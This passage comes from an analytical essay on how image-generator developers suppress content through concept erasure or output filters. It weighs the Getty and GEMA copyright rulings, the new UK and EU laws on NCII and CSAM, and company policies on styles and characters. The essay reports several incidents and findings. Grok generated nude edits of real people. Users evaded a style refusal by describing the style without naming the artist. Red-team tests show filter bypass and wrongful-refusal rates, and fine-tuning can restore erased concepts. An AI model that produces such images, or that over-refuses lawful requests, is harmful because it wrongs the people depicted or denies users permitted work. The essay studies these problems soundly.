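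That was a practical success for filtering, but the court did not endorse it. Stability had blocked the prompts in evidence, and nobody established whether other wordings would produce the same pictures. In a second High Court ruling, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the judge dismissed the abandoned claims but insisted that the order explain the circumstances, so that no one could later suggest she had decided them on their merits.

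English law forbids importing or distributing an "infringing copy" of a work, and Getty's one remaining copyright claim was that Stable Diffusion was such a copy. Under the provision Getty relied on, an imported article is an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the model met this test because training it had involved copying Getty's photographs, which would have been infringement in the UK. Getty did not claim that the model's weights contained the photographs.

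The judge agreed that an "article" need not be a physical object, so a file of weights can count. But she held that an infringing copy must have contained the work at some point. She compared the weights with the memory chip in *Sony v Ball*, a 2004 case about copied PlayStation games. The chip was an infringing copy for the fraction of a second in which it held the game's data, and stopped being one when the data disappeared. She found that Stable Diffusion's weights had never held Getty's photographs.

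The experts' evidence supported the judge on the general point. The LAION-5B dataset, at about 220 terabytes, is roughly 64,000 times larger than the version 1 weights, at about 3.44 gigabytes, so the weights can't store all the pictures. They could still store a few, and the experts agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce nearly identical copies of training images, most often when the data contains many duplicates. Getty had no evidence that this had happened to any photograph in the case, so the judgment doesn't settle what would follow if a claimant could show that a model had memorised their picture.

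A German court reached the opposite result a week later. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT could reproduce in response to simple prompts. The Munich Regional Court held that the lyrics were fixed in the models' weights and that this was a reproduction under German copyright law, as was displaying the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers. It held OpenAI, not the users, responsible for the displayed copies.

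The two courts disagreed less than the results suggest. Getty conceded that the weights contained no copies, while GEMA could show that the model reproduced lyrics. In its report on training, the US Copyright Office similarly considers that weights may infringe if a model has retained substantial protected expression from a work. All three positions depend mainly on whether a model has memorised a work, which leaves the harder case of characters unresolved. A model that can draw Yoda in any pose need not have memorised any particular picture of him, but it has evidently learned the distinctive traits that copyright protects.

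The English position may also change. In December 2025 the High Court gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", because the question was new and important and lawyers could reasonably disagree about it, but refused Stability permission to challenge the trademark findings. The law firm Mills & Reeve expects the appeal to depend on whether an infringing copy has to be an actual copy, and whether the judge was right that Stable Diffusion contained none. It also says the Munich decision could interest the judges, although it isn't binding in the UK. The case reached the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

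### Editing weights or filtering outputs

The rulings give developers different reasons to choose between an edit and a filter. On the High Court's reasoning, a model that has never contained a copy is not an infringing copy, so editing its weights doesn't improve the developer's position on that point. The developer's remaining copyright risk in the UK comes from training there and from the pictures users receive, and a filter can deal with the pictures. If Getty wins its broader argument on appeal, editing may still not help, because the complaint would concern how the model was made rather than what it can draw.

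Under the Munich ruling, a filter can keep further copies off the screen, but it leaves the copy in the weights, which a developer would have to remove. Ordinary concept erasure might not be enough, because Suriyakumar and colleagues found that further training on harmless pictures can bring an erased target back. A claimant could cite such a result as evidence that the information had never left the weights, though no court seems to have ruled on an erased model yet.

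The comparison with the memory chip suggests something similar. If the chip stopped being an infringing copy once the game's data had gone, a model that had memorised a photograph might stop being one once an edit had truly destroyed the memorised copy. But the developer would need to remove that particular photograph, perhaps with a method like the one in *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, and test whether the model still produced near-exact copies. Erasing the photographer's style would remove too much and would not address the memorised copy.

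Filters still matter because many claims concern what users see. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Anthropic had put software between the model and its users to screen out infringing text, and the authors suing it did not allege that users had received any copies of their books. The Copyright Office's report on training also suggests that such safeguards can help a developer's fair use defence. In Europe, an adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot reproduces news articles, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. This advice doesn't bind the court, but it gives developers in the EU another reason to control outputs.

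A company that runs its own service can therefore start with a filter for characters and clean its training data to keep out stray logos. A company that publishes its weights can't count on a filter staying in place, so an edit to the weights is more useful to it, if the edit survives further training. Copyright law currently gives neither company a general duty to suppress a living illustrator's style, and an artist who wants hers suppressed mostly has to rely on the developer's goodwill or on the claims still pending in *Andersen*.

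## What the law on sexual images asks of developers

Copyright law leaves developers largely free to imitate an illustrator's style, but in 2026 the UK and the EU both brought in rules on sexual images that apply to image generators themselves. These rules forbid sexual images of children, and of real people who never agreed to them, but not nudity in itself. Erasing "nudity" from a model therefore suppresses a great deal of lawful material, and users may still be able to make some of the images the law forbids.

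### Four legal categories

When a developer bans "sexual content", the ban usually takes in four kinds of image that the law treats differently.

| Category | What makes an image unlawful | Does the picture alone reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity, such as a life drawing | Usually nothing | There is usually nothing to reveal |
| Pornography of consenting adults | Letting children see it | No, because it depends on the viewer |
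| NCII | Making or publishing it without the consent of the real person shown | No, because it depends on who she is and what she agreed to |
| CSAM | The apparent age of the person shown | Usually, though ages close to 18 are hard to judge |

Adults may lawfully view most pornography, but websites may have to keep children away from it. The UK's Online Safety Act has required pornographic sites to check visitors' ages since July 2025, and in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) the US Supreme Court upheld a similar law in Texas. A company can meet such a rule by checking its users' ages, without changing its model.

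A realistic picture of a naked woman looks the same whether a model invented her, she asked for the picture herself, or a former boyfriend made it from her holiday photographs. Only the boyfriend's picture is NCII. To recognise it as NCII, somebody has to know who she is and what she agreed to, and the image alone doesn't provide that information.

With CSAM, the picture alone is usually enough to show that it is illegal, at least in the UK. According to the government's factsheet on the Crime and Policing Act 2026, a "pseudo-photograph" is an image that appears to be a photograph, whether made "by computer-graphics or otherwise howsoever". If it gives the impression of showing a child, the law treats it as showing one, even if the child never existed. US law is less simple. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on images that only appeared to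 show minors, and Congress replaced it with a narrower ban on computer images that people can't distinguish from pictures of a real child.

### The Grok scandal

Around the turn of 2026, users of the social network X discovered that its built-in chatbot, Grok, would edit photographs of real people on request. A user could reply to a picture a woman had posted of herself, tell Grok to undress her or put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly. According to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026), users could generate thousands of nude images of people, including minors.

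X first limited image generation to paying subscribers, who could continue as before. In mid-January it blocked all users, including subscribers, from using Grok to edit real people into revealing clothing. X could do this within days because Grok ran on the company's own servers.

Governments also reacted quickly. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. On 12 January Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X, and the European Commission opened one later that month. Also on 12 January, the UK's technology secretary announced a plan to make creating or requesting NCII a "priority" offence under the Online Safety Act (Hanson and Levitt, 2026, *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*). Platforms have to take active steps against priority offences without waiting for complaints.

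Parliament had already passed a law in the summer of 2025 making it a crime to create such images or ask for them, but the government had not brought the offence into force. The law firm Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) credits the Grok controversy with ending the delay. The offence took effect on 6 February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Intimate image-related offences in Data (Use and Access) Act enter into force*.

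The scandal probably also influenced the EU. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, contained no ban on tools that undress people. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, traces the ban to the member states' negotiating position of March 2026, when the European Parliament also added an equivalent. The ban took effect on 2 December.

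### Whom the rules bind

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act, criminal offence | Users | Publishing NCII | In force since May 2025 |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act, removal duty | Platforms that host users' content | Removing NCII within 48 hours of a valid request | In force since 19 May 2026 |
| UK creation offence | Users | Creating NCII or asking for it | In force since 6 February 2026 |
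| UK offence on intimate image generators | Makers and suppliers of tools | Tools for creating intimate images of people | In force since 29 June 2026 |
| UK offence on child sexual abuse image generators | Makers, suppliers and possessors of tools | Tools made or adapted to create CSAM | Passed, but not yet in force in August 2026 |
| EU AI Act ban | Companies that offer AI systems or use them professionally | Systems that generate NCII or CSAM | In force since 2 December 2026 |

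The American rules are the least demanding for developers. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) explains that the criminal offence covers authentic intimate images and "digital forgeries", or deepfakes. Under the Act, a forgery must look authentic to a reasonable person, which excludes cartoons and crude montages. The offence also requires publication, so a man who generates a nude picture of a colleague and keeps it to himself does not commit it.

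Once a platform receives a valid request, it has 48 hours to remove the image and any duplicates. The law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) puts the civil penalty at $53,088 per violation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the requirement. When enforcement began in May, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore requests or offer no way to make them.

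Whether this duty applies to an image generator depends on how the company runs it. Another law firm, Nelson Mullins (2025), quotes the definition of a covered platform, which must serve the public and primarily provide "a forum for user-generated content". A website where people make and share pictures might qualify, but a company that only publishes weights does not obviously run a forum. The FTC has prepared a warning letter for "nudify" services, which produce fake nudes from ordinary photographs. The letter cites the lack of a process for requesting removal, but it is not a formal finding that the recipient broke the law.

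Even a nudify service that the Act covers can comply with the removal duty by taking pictures down after somebody complains. Concept erasure does not help with this, which requires a complaints form, staff to read the complaints, and software that finds copies.

The UK regulates the tools used to make sexual images. Section 99 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer a "thing" for use as a generator of purported intimate images. A "thing" includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form", which is broad enough to cover a file of model weights. The test is whether a reasonable person, looking at all the circumstances, would think the developer made or supplied the tool for that use, so prosecutors don't have to prove what the developer intended. An app that advertises its ability to undress people in photographs would clearly meet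 this test. A general-purpose model such as FLUX probably would not, but an add-on trained to make FLUX remove clothing probably would.

Consent is relevant only to a defence, for which the accused must prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool to create intimate images of anyone who had not consented. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, and directors who agreed to the offence are liable along with the company. A website that unknowingly hosts somebody else's tool commits no offence if it removes the tool promptly on finding out. This hosting rule matters for concept erasure because many people download models from sharing sites rather than from the developer.

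The offence on tools for creating CSAM, in section 72 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, is stricter. It covers possession as well as making and supplying, the maximum sentence is five years, and having taken reasonable steps is not a defence. A person who possessed or supplied such a tool can plead that they had no cause to suspect what it was. In its factsheet, the government promises that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers", because its target is offenders who optimise models to produce abuse images. The wording of section 72 broadly supports that promise, since it covers only tools made or adapted for creating CSAM. If an offender retrains a company's general-purpose model for that purpose, the offender rather than the company has made such a tool.

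In the UK, the Act will also require platforms to remove NCII within 48 hours of a notification and to prevent people from uploading it again, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties as crime bill* (2026). Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* reports that the government can extend the online safety duties that already apply to social networks and search engines to providers of AI services.

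The EU has gone furthest in regulating general-purpose generators. The new text of its AI Act, quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), prohibits placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that generates realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. A parallel clause covers CSAM. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

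The conditions for providers, the companies that put a system on the market, are narrower than that text, which taken literally would ban any generator that ever produced such an image. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a provider breaks the rule by offering a system whose intended purpose is to generate NCII or CSAM, or by offering one for which such images are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without having taken reasonable and adequate safety measures. The second condition could apply to a general-purpose product such as Grok, whatever its maker intended.

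According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the ban applies differently to deployers, the people and organisations that use somebody else's system. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes purely personal, non-professional use. National criminal law, rather than the ban, therefore covers a teenager who uses AI at home to undress a classmate in a photograph.

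The digital rights network EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) accepts that the harms are real but argues that legislators rushed the ban and should have used the AI Act's existing procedure for updating its list of prohibitions. It also objects that companies can still export systems that the Act prohibits within the EU. The Brussels Times reported that 81 members of the European Parliament also complained, in the week before the ban took effect, that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it.

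### Why erasing nudity is a poor fit for NCII

An image is NCII if it shows a real person in a sexual way without their consent. An edit that erases nudity addresses only the sexual content, so it affects a drawing of an invented woman in a bath in the same way as a fake nude of somebody's colleague, although only the fake nude wrongs anyone.

The edit can also miss harmful images. Many of the pictures in the Grok scandal showed women in bikinis or underwear. The standard tests for nudity erasure mostly count exposed body parts, so a model could pass them and still depict a stranger in lingerie. British law treats a person wearing only underwear as being in an intimate state, whereas the EU ban refers to "intimate parts" and sexually explicit activities. A developer who wants to comply with both needs to test for more than exposed body parts.

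Erasing the person is no easier. Researchers have removed dozens of celebrities from a model by name, but most victims of NCII are not celebrities. A model that was never trained on pictures of a colleague has nothing about her in its weights to erase, and the user can upload her photograph with the request. *ForceForget* found that most existing model edits failed when researchers supplied a nude picture as the starting point, whereas Grok's users supplied ordinary photographs.

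Consent is even harder to account for by editing a model, because the edited model has no information about who is asking. It processes a request for a nude portrait the same way whether the woman in the photograph uploaded it or a stranger did. A service could at least require proof that the person in the photograph has agreed.

A filter that checks both the uploaded photograph and the finished picture fits these laws better. Cuatrecasas notes that under the EU rules, altering existing material does not count as manipulation if it neither exposes more of the person's intimate parts nor changes the nature of any sexual activity shown. Brightening a nude photograph is therefore allowed, but removing a bikini top from a beach photograph requires the woman's consent. A program can estimate that difference by comparing the two pictures, so a service could refuse every edit that exposes more of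 a real person's body. This would block some consensual edits, such as an artist's edits to photographs of herself, but would still allow pictures of the Venus de Milo and invented nudes.

There is still a reasonable case for erasing nudity. NCII requires both a real person and sexual content, so a model that can't draw a naked body can't put anyone's face on one, and the developer doesn't have to identify anyone. When a company publishes its model's weights, erasure may be the only protection that goes with them, and it would presumably help the company show a British court that it had taken reasonable steps. However, people can train the model further. The UK factsheet describes offenders doing this with ordinary models to produce CSAM, then selling the results. Erasure makes this harder but is unlikely to stop a determined person with suitable pictures.

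### Why the law on CSAM reaches the training data

A developer who copies an illustrator's paintings for training can argue fair use, but there is no comparable argument for copying CSAM. UK law forbids making, possessing or distributing it, so a company with such images in its training set has a legal problem before it trains anything, regardless of what it later suppresses in the model. Copying the images also harms the children in them, because each copy is a further record of their abuse.

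In 2023, researchers at Stanford University found links to known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in LAION-5B. LAION took its datasets offline and released a cleaned version in 2024. That year, several large developers adopted principles drawn up by the child protection charity Thorn and the group All Tech Is Human. Developers who follow them choose their sources carefully, check the data before training, and remove and report any CSAM they find. They also keep pictures of children apart from adult sexual material, because a model that learns from both may be able to combine them. This last principle is the closest to concept erasure, because it concerns what a model can do with pictures that are individually lawful.

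Once section 72 is in force, some models will themselves be illegal to possess. The UK factsheet explains that offenders train models on abuse images or on the likeness of a particular child, and that these models were not previously illegal. It cites a web page found by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes CSAM, which linked to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. Under section 72, unlike in the Getty case, it doesn't matter whether the weights contain a picture, because the offence depends on what somebody made or adapted the model to do.

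The ban on making CSAM also makes it hard to test whether safeguards against it work. To test whether a model has stopped drawing a harmless subject such as churches, researchers generate hundreds of pictures and count how many still show one. If they did the same for CSAM, each failure could be a crime. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, told the House of Lords' opposition spokesman that the law blocked companies from testing models for CSAM, NCII and extreme pornography, or exposed them to significant legal risk if they tried.

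Under the Act, ministers can authorise particular organisations to test models, subject to conditions, and those organisations have a defence if a test produces illegal images. BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that the testers would include technology companies and child safety charities, and could examine models before release. Some campaigners thought the plan did not go far enough. Ministers have had the power to make the necessary regulations since 29 June 2026. The Act doesn't oblige developers to submit their models for testing.

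### How this differs from copyright and trademark

A developer can license Mickey Mouse from Disney, and one contract can cover millions of future pictures. An intimate image, however, needs consent for that particular image. The EU text requires this consent to be freely given, specific, informed and explicit "for that generation or manipulation", so a general clause in a website's terms of use would hardly be enough. Nobody can give permission for CSAM, so a developer's only option is to prevent it.

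The three fields also differ in how the law treats pictures kept private. Somebody who generates a picture of Mickey Mouse or a logo and keeps it private is unlikely to be liable. In the UK, creating NCII is a crime even if the creator never shows it to anyone, whereas the US offence requires publication. A British service therefore can't prevent the offence by relying on users to keep images private or by stopping them from sharing.

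The law on sexual images is stricter than copyright law but does not require developers to prevent every failure. The British defence requires "all reasonable steps" and the EU rule "reasonable and adequate" safety measures. Both resemble the best-efforts standard that Bogen and colleagues proposed. In OpenAI's test, about 0.5% of hostile sexual prompts got through. If requests to undress real people succeeded at the same rate, 100,000 requests would produce about 500 images of victims. The EU ban is only days old, so no court has decided whether an image that appears once in 200 attempts is "reproducible".

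## Who decides what a model may not show

A researcher running an erasure experiment types in a word such as "nudity", but when a company removes a concept from a product, somebody has to choose the word, decide what it covers, hear objections and make exceptions. Legislators have done part of this work for sexual images of children and of real people, but very little for styles, parodies or nude drawings. *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (2025), a study of the rules for generative AI products, notes that companies have mostly had to write these rules themselves, and that researchers know little about how well companies enforce them.

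### Living artists and Studio Ghibli

In March 2025 OpenAI released an image generator built into its GPT-4o model. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the generator could imitate some artists when users named them, which had raised concerns among artists. The company therefore made it refuse requests for images in the style of a living artist. No law required this. OpenAI chose to limit the refusal to living artists, so users could still request images in the style of Van Gogh. It described no way for artists who welcomed imitation to lift the refusal.

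Users were soon generating large numbers of pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio. OpenAI said, according to The Decoder, that it blocked artists' names but allowed studio styles so that fans could make creative work. ChatGPT sometimes refused Ghibli requests anyway. Allowing studio styles was a change of policy, since OpenAI's earlier models had refused the styles of both living artists and studios, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025). The distinction was also odd, because Ghibli's look owes a great deal to its co-founder Hayao Miyazaki, then a living artist. The rule blocked his name but allowed much the same style under the studio's name.

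Even for individual artists, the rule protected the name much better than the style, because users could get round it by describing the style instead. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 4o image generation Hitting the "content policies" restrictions on literally EVERYTHING*, someone explained that the system had refused a request because it named the photographer Alex Webb, and suggested describing the look in adjectives and photographic terms.

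It is unclear whether the rule still applies. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character* reported that OpenAI had extended it to its video generator in autumn 2025. But OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 doesn't mention artists' styles, and neither does the card for version 2.5, published in September. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid attempts to infringe intellectual property, but imitating a style wouldn't normally count as infringement. The product may still refuse requests to imitate an artist's style, but an illustrator can't find out from these documents.

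### Characters, from opting out to licensing

OpenAI launched Sora 2, a video generator with its own social app, at the end of September 2025. Living people had to opt in before others could use their likeness, but users could generate characters unless the owners opted out. eWeek's *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2* describes the resulting videos, including ones of Pikachu, Mario and a dictatorial SpongeBob SquarePants giving a speech.

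Under an opt-out rule, silence counts as permission. A large studio can easily send a list of its characters to every AI company, but the author of a small web comic has to learn that the product exists and then repeat the request for each competing product. Even well-represented owners objected. Cartoon Brew reported that talent agencies and studios warned their clients to opt out, and according to Fortune (2025), two of the biggest agencies opted out on their clients' behalf.

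OpenAI changed course within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in *Sora update #1* that owners would get more detailed control, similar to the opt-in rule for people. They would be able to specify how users could depict their characters, "including not at all", and might share in the revenue. He also warned that some forbidden videos would still get through.

Altman's principle was to "let rightsholders decide", which gives them more power than copyright does because they can veto lawful parodies as well as infringing pictures.

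In December 2025 Disney sent Google a cease-and-desist letter, and Google's image tools later began refusing prompts for Disney characters. TechRadar quotes the message users received, which cited "concerns from third-party content providers". From this, users could tell roughly who was behind the refusal but not which characters were blocked. The block was also uneven. In *Google Gemini Blocking Disney-Related Generative Content, But Testing Proves Otherwise*, Haughton describes generating some Disney images without difficulty.

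In the same month, Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters to OpenAI for three years, for use in both Sora and ChatGPT's image generator. OpenAI's (2025) published list included Mickey Mouse and illustrated or animated versions of Iron Man. The agreement excluded actors' likenesses and voices, so it covered Iron Man's armour but not Robert Downey Jr.'s face. Android Authority's *Good luck using Nano Banana to fake your Disney vacation* described the rights as exclusive. A character might therefore have been missing from Google's tools for commercial reasons, rather than because anyone thought the pictures harmful.

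In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, and Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that the licensing deal with Disney was off and that no money had changed hands. Disney has since agreed to let TikTok users make short videos drawing on its films and series, under an August deal reported in CBS News' *Disney deal with TikTok will let people use Marvel, Pixar, Star Wars*. In November, Adobe (2026) announced a wider alliance with Disney, whose theme-park designers already use private models customised with its characters, environments and "visual styles".

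Nobody legally owns an artistic style. Disney can still control a model that reproduces its house style, because it owns the pictures used to train it and decides who may use the model. An illustrator could in principle do the same with her portfolio, but this wouldn't stop a general-purpose generator from imitating her style.

### People shown in the picture

OpenAI has used three default rules for pictures of real people. With its DALL-E models, it tried to block every picture of a public figure. With GPT-4o, it allowed pictures of adult public figures unless they opted out. OpenAI said such pictures can be useful in education, history, satire and political speech. With Sora 2, living people had to opt in.

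Dead people can't opt in, and at first OpenAI let users depict them freely. Users made videos of Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy and Malcolm X (Michigan Public, 2025). OpenAI blocked depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. only after his estate complained. A rule that depends on complaints mostly protects people whose representatives are organised enough to make them. PC Gamer's *OpenAI stops itself from generating 'disrespectful' Martin Luther King Jr. deepfakes* quotes the objection that many dead people have no well-known, well-funded estate to complain for them.

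An opt-out rule could not work for intimate images, because a woman whose colleague uploads her photograph has no reason to know that she should have objected beforehand. Nobody else can consent for her either. OpenAI's current policies forbid non-consensual intimate content outright, and they require consent for other realistic pictures of a real person if the result could mislead people about whether it is authentic.

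### Adult content and CSAM

In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. He replied to critics that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (2025). The company delayed the feature twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the reversal to opposition from staff, investors and advisors. In September the feature still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

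The feature would have covered only text, and Parameter reported that the restrictions on explicit images, audio and video would have stayed. OpenAI's usage policies contain no general ban on sexual content for adults, so the restriction on images comes from the way the company runs its products. An art teacher who reads only those policies might reasonably expect the image generator to draw a nude.

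OpenAI's rules on CSAM leave no such room. Its policies forbid the material "whether or not any portion is AI generated", and no owner or subject could lift that prohibition. OpenAI checks uploads against known abuse images, sends matches to the US clearing house for such reports and bans the user.

Even with images of children, a company has to decide where the boundary lies, because software must estimate people's ages. When OpenAI released GPT-4o's image generator, it refused to edit realistic photographs of children and set its classifier to treat doubtful cases as children. In a test on almost 4,000 pictures, the classifier identified 97% of the 1,113 realistic pictures of children, or about 1,080. But only 80% of the pictures it labeled this way were correct, so it must have mislabeled about 270 others. Some young-looking adults presumably couldn't edit photographs of themselves.

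| Target | Who names it | Who sets the boundary | Who can object | Who can lift the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A living illustrator's style | The developer | The developer, often by name alone | The artist and users, informally | The developer |
| A character | The owner, or the developer after a complaint | The developer, guided by the owner | Parodists and critics, by asking the developer | The owner, through a licence |
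| Adult nudity | The developer | The developer's policy and classifiers | Users, where an appeal exists | The developer |
| An intimate image of a real adult | Legislators | Legislators and courts | The person shown | Only the person shown, though a company may still refuse |
| CSAM | Legislators | Legislators and courts, with software estimating age | Users whose lawful pictures a classifier has misjudged | Nobody |

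Researchers also set boundaries when they write benchmarks. Bogen and colleagues argue that there is no obvious or appropriate way to turn an open-ended aim such as suppressing "Spiderman" into a task that an algorithm can carry out. Researchers still have to choose a way before they can run a test, and existing benchmarks disagree about whether a model should still be able to generate a nude statue after sexual content is removed. A company that adopts one of these benchmarks also adopts its answer, probably without consulting artists.

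### Whether restrictions spread

One argument against using the same tool for every target is that rules for the most serious content may spread to disputed content. Hardly anyone opposes a company building a system to block CSAM. Once the system exists, adding another target takes little work. UCE needs one more term in a formula, and a filter that follows a written policy may need only one more sentence. The company can no longer tell a studio or a government that blocking is impossible. It may also handle parody or figure drawing with practices that suit CSAM, such as secrecy, a low threshold for blocking and a refusal to make exceptions.

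According to the system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI uses the same safety model to check requests and finished pictures for sexual content, hate, politics and everything else. One of its test categories, called "Other", covers material the system should guard against, and a footnote lists "religious satire" as an example. Satire of religion is lawful in many countries and has a long history in cartoons. OpenAI doesn't explain which satire it means, and the test prompts were meant to break its rules, so the footnote doesn't show that the product refuses all religious satire.

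OpenAI published more informative figures in 2025. Human testers wrote prompts meant to get around the safeguards, though some of these prompts asked for permitted pictures. With filters alone, the system produced forbidden output 4.5% of the time and wrongly refused 5.9% of permitted requests. When OpenAI also let the chatbot refuse requests, forbidden output fell to 2.9%, but wrongful refusals rose to 14.4%. They rose much less on prompts about erotic content, from 8.8% to 11.6%, so the added refusals were mostly on other subjects. On prompts that resembled ordinary use, wrongful refusals rose only from 0.4% to 0.7%.

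Users report similar problems with Google's tools. In the forum thread *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, a developer building a virtual fitting room complained that the model often refused sleepwear and beachwear. Another user guessed that Google was reacting to the Grok scandal. If that is right, a scandal about undressing real people also made the model less useful for selling ordinary clothes.

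OpenAI's conduct is also evidence against the argument. In March 2025 it relaxed its rules on public figures and studio styles while strengthening its protections against CSAM, so a company with shared safeguards can loosen some rules as it tightens others. It also closes the accounts of users who upload known CSAM and reports them, but only refuses a request for an Alex Webb photograph. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, the company's rules for its models' behaviour at that time reserved the "prohibited" category for sexual content involving minors and allowed erotica in some contexts.

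In the documented cases, restrictions on disputed content mostly followed outside pressure. Google blocked Disney's characters after Disney sent a letter, and King's estate requested the block on his likeness. OpenAI limited Sora's videos of public figures only after an outcry from families and an actors' union, according to NPR's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026). A shared tool probably helped companies comply faster, but Disney would have sent its letter anyway, and Google could have built a separate filter for characters. To isolate the effect of sharing a tool, researchers would need to compare companies with shared and separate tools over several years, which nobody seems to have done.

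### What users can see and challenge

Defenders of a shared tool can reply that one system is easier to inspect than several. If a company published a single list of blocked targets, with the reason for each and a way to appeal, critics could see restrictions spreading and object. This would address much of the worry, but no company in these examples has published such a list.

OpenAI is partly transparent about its restrictions. Its usage policies include a log with 14 dated entries going back to February 2021, so anyone can follow changes to the written rules. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* discloses that the company uses classifiers and "blocklists", among other tools, but does not list the blocked terms. The EU's Digital Services Act also requires reports on moderation, which OpenAI describes as covering government orders, complaints and the use of automated tools. A company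 can report on all of these without naming any blocked characters.

OpenAI provides an appeal form for users who think it has wrongly taken action over their content or activity, with additional routes in the UK, Australia and Brazil. It is unclear whether this helps with a single refused picture. In *Moderation cannot be appealed, is this an OpenAI trick?*, a user describes asking for a fine-art photograph of a woman wrapped in transparent plastic. The system rejected the request as "sexual" and referred the user to the help page, where the user found no way to appeal. In *Persistent 'Other Block Reason' error on Nano Banana Pro* (2026), a Google user reports that the only reason given was "Other". These are individual complaints and don't show how common the problem is.

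Publishing the terms blocked to prevent CSAM would be a mistake, because offenders could use the list to find words that still work. The same worry hardly applies to characters, since anyone can discover that a generator refuses Mickey Mouse by asking for him. Whether it uses one tool or several, a company could publish the characters and artists it blocks, along with who requested each block, and let an independent auditor examine the CSAM-related terms in confidence.

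### When the decision is in the weights

All these examples come from hosted services, where a company can reverse its decisions. OpenAI could allow depictions of public figures and then block those of King a few months later. If the Disney licence had gone ahead, OpenAI could have allowed 200 characters and blocked them again when the licence ended. It can also treat adults and children differently, and it reserves the right to grant approved partners exceptions to some of its rules.

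A developer who erases a concept before publishing a model makes the decision once for every later user, including people in countries with different laws. Users have no account through which to request an exception. The edit also remains after the copyright expires, so a model without Mickey Mouse would still lack him after every version of the character had entered the public domain. The developer can publish a new model, but people will have built products on the old one.

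Permissive decisions are just as hard to reverse. If OpenAI had published weights trained under the licence to draw Disney's characters, downloaded copies would still have been able to draw them after the deal collapsed.

An edit to published weights is therefore easiest to justify when nobody has the authority to permit the target, which among these examples is true only of CSAM. For nudity, the developer has to weigh the protection of people who might appear in fake nudes against the needs of artists and doctors, and neither side can appeal. The case is weakest for an illustrator's style, because she may change her mind and the law gives other people the right to imitate her. Users with enough technical skill can reverse an edit by training the model further, but they may not be the ones with the best reasons to do so.

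### A parody of Iron Man in Kelly McKernan's style

Suppose a cartoonist wants a picture of Iron Man in the style of Kelly McKernan for a comic strip mocking superhero films. McKernan has no general legal right to prevent the imitation, but under the rule OpenAI announced in 2025, ChatGPT would refuse the request whether or not McKernan objected. The cartoonist might still get something close by leaving out McKernan's name and describing the colours and brushwork.

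Disney can't forbid a parody that counts as fair use, but a generator that blocks Iron Man at Disney's request will block the parody too. If the OpenAI licence had gone ahead, a user's request for the parody might have been acceptable, subject to any conditions Disney had set on mocking its characters. If the picture shows Iron Man with his visor up, it may also use the likeness of the actor Robert Downey Jr. OpenAI's current rule on likenesses would probably allow a painted cartoon, because people are unlikely to think it is authentic.

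Courts can correct a company whose image generator blocks too little, but they can seldom do anything about excessive blocking. Legislators have left fair use to the courts, which can rule on it only if someone makes a picture and a rights holder such as Disney sues. If the generator refuses a cartoonist's request, the dispute will hardly ever reach a judge, because the cartoonist generally has no legal right to make a private company produce an image.

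The developer usually decides, within seconds and without knowing whether the cartoonist's strip exists. If the developer has instead erased both Iron Man and the artist's style from published weights, the cartoonist may get a generic man in armour, in no particular artist's style. An erasure benchmark would count both erasures as successes. The cartoonist would have nobody to appeal to, but could collect pictures of Iron Man and try to train the model to draw him again.
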